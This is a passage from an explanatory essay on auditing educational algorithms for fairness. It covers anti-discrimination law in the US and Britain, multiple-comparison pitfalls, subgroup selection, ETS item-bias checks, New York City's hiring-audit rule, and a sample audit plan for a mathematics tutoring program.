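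One advantage of being unlisted is that a developer is freer to treat the group differently. When Doroudi and Brunskill fitted separate models to simulated slow and fast learners, fewer slow learners moved on without learning the skill, but slightly more fast learners did. A fast learner harmed by this change would have no discrimination claim based on learning speed. If the developer had fitted the models by race, a student in the same position could say that the software had treated her worse because of her race.

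In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It said that, outside higher education, its precedents had recognised only two interests strong enough to justify treating people differently by race: remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law, and preventing serious danger in prisons. Improving a tutoring program's predictions is not one of those interests. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2020 that using race only to make predictions equally accurate need not count as disparate treatment. Her argument has some force, since nobody gets a bonus for their race, but a school that relied on it now would take a large risk.

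Separate models by sex have a similar problem. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The average was correct, but the Supreme Court held that the employer had discriminated against each individual woman. *Manhart* is an employment case, but a girl whose grade depended on a model of the average girl could make the same complaint.

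Auditing by race is much safer than modelling by race, because measuring errors doesn't change how the software treats anybody. A developer can probably compare several candidate models before release and choose the one with the most even error rates across races. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), another employment case, the Court said that employers may consider in advance how to design a test that is fair to all races, but it ruled against a city that threw out test results because too few Black candidates had passed.

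Federal officials have tried to extend the 2023 ruling. According to Gallegos (2026), the Department of Education sent a letter in February 2025 threatening the funding of schools with diversity programmes, but a court ruled against the letter that August, and the administration dropped its appeal in January 2026. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Agreement Protecting $4.9 Billion in Funding* (2026) announced a deal that permanently blocks related funding conditions in that state.

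The Justice Department's guidance of July 2025 matters more for unlisted groups. It warned against using neutral criteria as substitutes for race, such as targeting places because of their racial make-up. The California Department of Education's *Further Update Regarding Trump Administration’s Anti-Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Directives* stressed that the guidance is a set of non-binding recommendations. Still, a developer who fits separate urban and rural models should record that this was done to improve accuracy, not to reach Black students indirectly.

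In Britain, using a model that gives a pupil a worse result because of her race is direct discrimination, which a school can't justify. Section 158 of the Equality Act allows "positive action", proportionate steps to help people who share a characteristic overcome a disadvantage or meet a particular need. Extra reading lessons for a group that has fallen behind could qualify. A separate scoring model is harder to defend because it would change every pupil's result according to race, even if the pupil had no disadvantage to overcome.

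| Basis for separate models | United States | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Learning speed, reading level or location | Generally lawful, unless chosen as a substitute for race or sex | Generally lawful, but the school may have to justify a disadvantage to a listed group |
| Race | Very likely unlawful | Unlawful if it treats anyone worse, unless it is positive action |
| Sex | Probably unlawful | Unlawful if it treats anyone worse, unless it is positive action |
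| Disability | Lawful if it helps disabled students, and sometimes required | Lawful if it helps disabled students, and sometimes required |

Disability law permits treating disabled pupils differently only when it helps them. A model for dyslexic pupils that does not use response times may be an adjustment the school has to make. But a model built on the assumption that dyslexic pupils learn slowly would keep a quick dyslexic pupil on skills she had already learned, and she could complain that the school had held her back because of her disability.

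## Why the groups should be fixed before the audit

An auditor who is free to add unlisted groups could also add or drop groups after seeing the results. Kizilcec and Lee rule this out by requiring her to name the groups "a priori", but they don't explain why. There are good statistical reasons for the requirement, but an auditor who tests only the groups on her list may miss a group that the software fails.

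### False alarms

Suppose a tutoring program makes errors at the same rate for everyone, and an auditor compares 20 pairs of groups. She calls a gap significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, so each comparison has a 95% chance of producing no significant gap. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that all 20 produce no significant gap is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. She therefore has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant gap that is due only to chance. Real groups overlap (poorer pupils are more often weak readers, for example), which usually lowers this figure somewhat.

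Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, simulated an extreme version of the problem. They assigned 1,000 random two-valued attributes to 100 imaginary people and used a model that was right 75% of the time regardless of those attributes. Some attributes still showed a gap between groups by chance. Someone could therefore make the same model look biased or fair by choosing which attributes to report.

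The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, each gap has to meet a 0.25% threshold, and the chance of any false alarm falls to just under 5%. But the correction only works if readers know how many comparisons the auditor made. If she reports a single gap, they can't tell whether she compared one pair of groups or a hundred, unless she listed her comparisons beforehand.

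A dishonest auditor can also misuse the correction. Meding and Hagendorff tested a model that predicts how much medical care people will use, on survey data with 134 two-valued attributes. The model was 12.1 percentage points worse for one racial group at recognising people who would use a lot of care, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 23.8 points. After they corrected for testing all 134 attributes, the interval ran from −9.3 to 33.4 points, so the gap was no longer statistically significant. A company could therefore hide a racial gap by padding its audit with attributes nobody cares about, unless the audit is limited to a short list fixed in advance.

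Large gaps usually remain statistically significant after the correction. In the 1,000-student college course, the model missed 60% of failing rural students and 20% of failing urban ones. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 audits, so the gap would still be significant if the auditor had made 134 comparisons.

### Choosing the groups to get the answer

Even with a single attribute, an auditor can change the result by redrawing the groups. In the college course, the model missed 30 of the 50 rural students who failed. Suppose she counts students from small towns as rural, which moves 50 failing students out of the urban group, including ten the model missed. The miss rate falls from 60% to 40% for rural students and stays at 20% for urban ones. This halves the gap from 40 points to 20 without changing any predictions. She could also drop the rural group, arguing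 that 50 failing students are too few.

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, measured how much such choices can change a fairness score. They trained thousands of models to predict which Americans have public health insurance, and scored each one in 28 ways. They varied whether they merged all racial minorities into one group, whether they dropped small groups, and whether they used all the data or only part of it, such as people in Los Angeles. The score is the largest difference in error rates between any two groups, so 0 is perfectly fair and 1 is as unfair as possible. For 94.5% of the models, the score varied by at least 0.9 across the 28 evaluations. They examined two models closely, and could make each look perfectly fair by choosing how to evaluate it.

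These results probably overstate the danger for an ordinary audit. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, and an error rate based on a handful of people can easily be 0% or 100%. Some of the worst scores may therefore be noise, which an auditor would have good reason to exclude. But an auditor could also give that reason to hide a bad result, so the plan should set a minimum group size before anyone sees the scores.

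Reasonable definitions of a group can also give different results in large samples. Jaime and Kern (2024), in *Ethnic Classifications in Algorithmic Fairness*, used a large German survey and found that the gap in a model's errors could be twice as large under one definition of ethnicity as under another. Even an honest auditor may prefer the definition that gives the result she expected.

The fairness measure also needs to be fixed before the audit. Meding and Hagendorff tried 12 measures on the medical model. Eight indicated a bias against Black people and four a bias against white people.

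Even when the groups must be named early, a vendor can name only those for which it expects good results, or run the audit privately first and then present the version that passed as its original plan. Someone other than the vendor should therefore write the list, and the audit should use data the vendor hasn't seen.

### Combinations of attributes

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a model that looks fair by sex and by race but is extremely unfair to the combined groups. In a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, the model approves all the Black men and white women and nobody else. Its approval rate is 50% for each sex and each race, but either 100% or 0% for each combined group.

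| Approval rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Real models are unlikely to be this extreme, but milder cases occur. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), experiments have found that common methods for making models fairer often even out results for each attribute separately but leave substantial gaps between groups defined by a combination of attributes.

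An auditor could respond by testing every combination, but the number grows quickly. With four two-valued attributes, such as sex, disability, poverty and rural home, a group can specify either value of each attribute or ignore it. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possibilities, or 80 without the one that includes everybody. Ten attributes give 59,048 groups. If the auditor compared each of the 80 groups with everyone outside it at the 5% significance level, she would find about four false alarms on average in a fair program. The groups also become smaller as they specify more attributes. If the four attributes divided 1,000 students evenly, each of the 16 groups that specify all four would have about 62 students.

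She could stop at combinations of two attributes, the limit in both section 14 of the Equality Act and *Judge v. Marsh*. That would leave 32 groups and detect the problem in Kearns and colleagues' example, but most of the groups would be included only because they were easy to generate. It makes more sense to name the few combinations that somebody has a reason to worry about, and to treat checks of the rest as a search.

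### Groups that are missing or too small

An auditor who thinks of a group late may not have enough of its members to learn anything. The usual formula for the number of students needed in each of two equal groups, if she accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, is

n = [1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' true error rates and p is their average. To detect a false positive rate of 15% in one group against 10% in the other, the auditor needs about 685 students per group who could be false positives, which in the college example means students who passed. That course had only 150 rural students who passed, so she would probably have missed a gap of this size.

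Each extra comparison increases the number of students she needs per group. With 20 comparisons and a Bonferroni correction, the 1.96 in the formula becomes 3.02 and she needs about 1,300 students per group. An auditor who adds groups just in case is therefore less likely to detect a real gap in any of them.

Some statistical methods can make estimates from a small sample more precise. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) describes one for medical records, where checking each patient's true diagnosis is expensive. It combines the few checked records with the many unchecked ones to estimate the gaps between groups. A school that can afford to give a follow-up test to only some of its pupils has a similar problem.

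An auditor can't apply a fairness formula without data on who belongs to each group. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) notes that datasets usually don't record even membership of protected groups, so researchers have to estimate it from other sources. Privacy rules can also require developers to remove such details, as *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) points out about hospitals that pool patient records. Membership of groups the law doesn't list is often even harder to determine. A school that starts to suspect its software fails pupils with slow internet connections can't measure last year's connections, so it has to think of the group before it collects the data.

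### How test makers check their questions

For decades, makers of standardised tests have compared groups that they named in advance. ETS, which makes the GRE, checks its questions for "differential item functioning" (DIF), which occurs when people in different groups who know about the same amount perform very differently on a question. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) explains the procedure for non-specialists.

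ETS first names a reference group, generally white or male test-takers, and a focal group, such as Black, Hispanic or female test-takers. It then matches people by their total score, because a simple comparison of the groups would mix up an unfair question with a real difference in knowledge. Finally, it compares matched people's odds of answering the question correctly, where the odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. A statistic called Mantel-Haenszel combines the results from all score levels into one odds ratio, α, which ETS converts to its own scale:

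DIF = −2.35 × ln(α)

A negative value means that the question is harder for the focal group. Ignoring the sign, a question falls into category A if the value is less than 1 or not significantly different from zero, and into category C if the value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. All other questions fall into category B. For example, if 70% of boys with a given total score answer a question correctly, the question reaches category C when about 55% or fewer of the girls with that score do, assuming the pattern is the same at every score.

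Test makers at ETS choose category A questions where they can. They may use a category C question only if the test needs it, and they must document the need and have a reviewer confirm it. If a question is found to be in category C only after people have taken the test, reviewers who did not work on the test decide whether to remove the question before ETS reports any scores.

A statistical gap between groups doesn't by itself make a question unfair. Zieky gives the example of a question about breast cancer that women find easier than men with the same test score. It is fair in a licensing exam for nurses, who all need to know the answer, but could be unfair in a test of general knowledge. An auditor of a tutoring program could likewise use a fixed rule to flag gaps and have a person judge their causes.

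Zieky acknowledges that if many questions are unfair to the same group, the group's total scores will be too low and matching will hide the unfairness. ETS reduces this problem by removing suspicious questions from the total and matching people again. An auditor of tutoring software can avoid it by matching pupils on a test from outside the program.

Fixing a threshold in advance doesn't make it a good one. Zwick (2012) found in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* that the category C rule often fails to detect DIF even in large samples. According to *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more questions with real DIF.

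Test makers don't restrict themselves to legally protected groups either. The focal group can be English learners, for example. *Test Fairness*, from Smarter Balanced, a consortium that produces tests for American states, describes guidelines for reviewing test questions. Those guidelines list regional background, native language and socio-economic status alongside race, sex and disability. In practice, then, auditors can meet both of Kizilcec and Lee's requirements by adding groups that suit the application and naming them before the audit begins.

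### New York City's hiring audits

New York City sets the groups for an audit by law. Under Local Law 144 of 2021, an employer may use software that plays a large part in hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out what the auditor must calculate.

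The rule takes its categories from a form that employers already use to report the makeup of their staff to the federal government. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by seven racial and ethnic categories, and by the 14 combinations of the two. She then calculates an impact ratio, which compares each group's rate with that of the most selected group. She doesn't have to examine disability, age or religion, although employment law protects all three. She also doesn't have to examine anything specific to the job, such as whether an applicant speaks English as a second language.

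The required combinations of sex and race can change what an audit finds. In the rule's own example, with about 2,600 applicants, the ratio is 0.979 for women and at least 0.84 for every racial group, but 0.789 for Native American women. However, the software selected seven of only 17 Native American women, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90.

An auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. In the example, the 17 Native American women make up 0.7%, so the auditor could omit their ratio, the only one below 0.8. She would have to give a reason and still publish the group's size and selection rate, so a careful reader could calculate the ratio.

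The minimum group size should be a number of people rather than a percentage, because the reliability of a rate depends on how many people are in the group. In the rule's second example, the auditor must include Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander men because they make up 2.4% of the 168 applicants, although there are only four of them. In the first example, the auditor could leave out 32 women from the same ethnic category because their share of the total is smaller.

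Many auditors use a ratio of 0.8, after the "four-fifths rule" in federal guidelines on hiring, but the rule doesn't set a ratio that employers must reach. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, warn that computer scientists have built this number into popular fairness software as if it were the legal test.

Few employers seem to publish the audits. A 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues found audit reports from only 18 of 391 employers. The others may not have broken the law, which covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a person's conclusion. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The city has not enforced the law vigorously. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found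 one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

When the categories are fixed, an employer can't choose convenient groups, but it can still decide after a bad result that the law doesn't apply to it. An audit plan therefore needs a commitment to publish the results whatever they are.

### When nobody knows which group is at risk

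A list of groups written in advance can include only those that somebody has thought of. Mahamadou and colleagues found that 66 of the 73 healthcare studies they reviewed used demographic groups, mostly sex, race and age. None looked at disability, which the law protects, or at patients with limited English.

They also describe a breast cancer screening tool, cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, that worked equally well across racial, ethnic and age groups but worse for certain groups defined by features of the scan or the disease. An audit that compared only demographic groups would have passed the tool. They quote a software engineer from an earlier study who saw no way to anticipate such failures. "You just have to put your model out there", he said, and he would learn of a problem if someone complained.

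The hidden groups that Wachter describes in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* are harder to define before an audit, because nobody could list an unnamed pattern of clicks in advance.

As an alternative, Mahamadou and colleagues interviewed patients, clinicians and developers about three tools that Stanford's hospital system was considering, and asked whether any groups might be more likely to be harmed. They identified 11 groups from the answers. A clinician worried that a tool meant to reduce unnecessary blood tests would make mistakes with patients on dialysis, whose results fluctuate a lot. A developer of a heart tool pointed out that a reading suggesting disease in most people can be normal in a young Black athlete. Patients worried about people who can't read their hospital discharge instructions.

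The 11 groups are good evidence against relying on familiar categories, as the study argues, but they are also evidence that auditors can find unlisted groups before looking at any error rates. The study didn't test whether the tools worked worse for these groups, so it doesn't show how often such hunches are right. A school could look for unlisted groups by asking teachers, pupils and the help desk who struggles with its tutoring software and why.

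### Searching for badly served groups

Auditors can also use software to find groups that no one has suggested. They train a second model to predict, from students' recorded attributes, where the audited model makes mistakes. If the second model predicts frequent mistakes for, say, rural students who take evening classes, those students are a candidate group.

Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-served subgroup is equivalent to a known problem in machine learning. No method is likely to solve it quickly in every case, but standard techniques often work well enough. They also used the search to train fairer models, alternating between an algorithm that looks for the subgroup with the largest gap and another that adjusts the model to reduce that gap. On data about crime in American communities, the resulting models had roughly equal false positive rates across a very large set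 of groups defined from 18 attributes.

An auditor who searches for unfairly treated subgroups must still limit the search in advance, because any imperfect model is "unfair" to the group of people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues avoid this by fixing the attributes and the ways of combining them before the search begins. They criticise an earlier method by Zhang and Neill for considering all possible subgroups, which creates a severe multiple-comparisons problem.

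The usual safeguard is to search in one half of the data and test the result in the other. Suppose 2,000 students passed a course, and a model has a false positive rate of 10% for every group. The auditor sets half of them aside and searches the other 1,000, using four attributes that divide them into 16 groups of about 62. By chance, the worst of the 16 will typically have a rate of around 17%. The same group's rate in the half she set aside will probably be close to 10%, because she didn't use those students to choose the group.

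The safeguard makes real problems harder to confirm. The second half would again contain only about 62 of the group's members, so if the group's true rate were 17%, she would get a significant result less than half the time. Failing to confirm the gap therefore doesn't show that there is no gap. She should publish the results from both halves, add the group to the list for the next audit, and plan to collect enough data on it then.

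If she splits students at random, both halves will contain students from the same schools. A problem caused by one school's timetable or teachers may then appear in both halves and seem confirmed. Keeping each school's students in the same half is safer.

This approach has two inherent limits. First, some algorithms are never audited again. Ofqual's model was meant to grade a single year's students, so a search would have had to use the 2019 data, before results day. Second, a search finds only groups that the recorded variables can describe. A tutoring company with no data on reading would not discover that its program fails weak readers, though it might find a group that happens to include many of them.

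Interviews and searches therefore work best together. In *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) drew on input from more than 350 people in 58 countries. They advise developers to identify in advance the groups that matter in a particular context, and they include data analysis among the ways to find them. Meding and Hagendorff likewise accept unplanned comparisons if researchers label them as exploratory. Kizilcec and Lee's "necessary" is right for any gap that an auditor wants to present as established, but too strong if it rules out looking for others.

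### A plan for a mathematics tutor

Suppose several neighbouring American school districts use the same mathematics tutoring program and want to audit whether it moves pupils in some groups on before they have learned a skill. The districts expect 20,000 middle-school pupils to take part. After talking to teachers and pupils, they choose ten groups and compare each with all the pupils outside it.

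| Group | Reason for including it | Definition and data source | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black pupils | Title VI | Enrolment form | 4,000 |
| Hispanic pupils | Title VI | Enrolment form | 4,600 |
| Girls | Title IX | Enrolment form | 9,800 |
| Disabled pupils | Section 504 and the ADA | Special education or Section 504 plan in force on 1 September | 2,600 |
| English learners | Equal Educational Opportunities Act | District's list of English learners on 1 September | 1,800 |
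| Black girls | Title VI and Title IX together | Enrolment form | 1,950 |
| Poorer pupils | May have no quiet place or good computer at home | Eligible for free or reduced-price meals | 9,000 |
| Rural pupils | A slow connection can look like hesitation | Home address in a rural area on the current NCES map | 2,500 |
| Pupils who start behind | The program may mistake lucky guesses for learning | Fewer than four of ten questions right on a test before practice | 5,000 |
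| Weak readers | Many exercises are word problems | Below the state standard in last spring's reading test | 6,000 |

The first four groups come from the federal lists, and "Black girls" combines two listed attributes. Federal law protects English learners, although language isn't a listed attribute. The last four groups are specific to this application. Two of these are defined by a fixed score rather than as the lowest quarter of pupils, so they can shrink if pupils improve.

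The auditor picks one skill at random for each pupil, so that everyone counts once. The pupil takes a short test on that skill two weeks after the program records it as learned. The audit measures the share of each group that fails. The test uses plain wording and can be read aloud, because otherwise it might fail weak readers for the same reason the program does.

With ten comparisons, the Bonferroni correction requires a significance level of 0.5% for each. The auditor then needs about 1,160 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 15% and 10%. The plan sets the minimum group size at 1,200, which all ten groups should meet.

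**Threshold.** The districts decide that a gap of five percentage points is too large. No law gives them this number. They chose it by asking how many children it represents, which for 1,800 English learners is 90. The auditor calculates a 99.5% confidence interval for each gap and applies these rules:

| Result | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fail | The group's failure rate is at least five points higher, and the interval excludes zero |
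| Pass | The whole interval is below five points |
| Undecided | Anything else |

Suppose 270 of the 1,800 English learners fail the follow-up test (15%), compared with 1,820 of the other 18,200 pupils (10%). The gap is 5 points, with an interval from 2.6 to 7.4, so the program fails the audit for this group. Among rural pupils, 300 of 2,500 fail the test (12%), compared with 1,790 of the other 17,500 (10.2%). The interval runs from −0.2 to 3.7 points, so the program passes for this group. There may still be a small gap, but the auditor has good evidence that it is below the limit. If the result were only "undecided", the program's maker could not claim that the audit had found the program fair.

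The plan also names the groups it leaves out. The districts expect about 800 Asian pupils and 400 pupils with dyslexia, too few for a pass or fail verdict, so the auditor will publish their results with intervals instead. Teachers will review the dyslexic pupils' records one by one, because disability law can protect a pupil without group statistics. The districts don't record religion, so the audit can't cover it. A school in England would keep the application-specific groups but change the legal ones, for example by separating Bangladeshi pupils from other Asian pupils if there are enough of them.

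The main measure tracks how often the program moves pupils on too early, so it would miss a program that held everybody back for weeks. The auditor will therefore also test some pupils on skills that the program lists as not yet learned, and publish how many pass in each group. She will label these results exploratory, because the plan sets no threshold for them.

The districts publish the plan, with its date, before anyone sees a follow-up score, and commit to publishing the results. Once the ten planned comparisons are complete, the auditor searches half of the schools for other badly served groups, then checks her findings in the other half. If the search suggests that the program poorly serves pupils who joined their school mid-year, those pupils become the eleventh group on next year's list, and the significance level for every group falls from 0.5% to 0.45%. To keep the list short,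 the districts may drop a group that has passed two years in a row, but not one that has failed.
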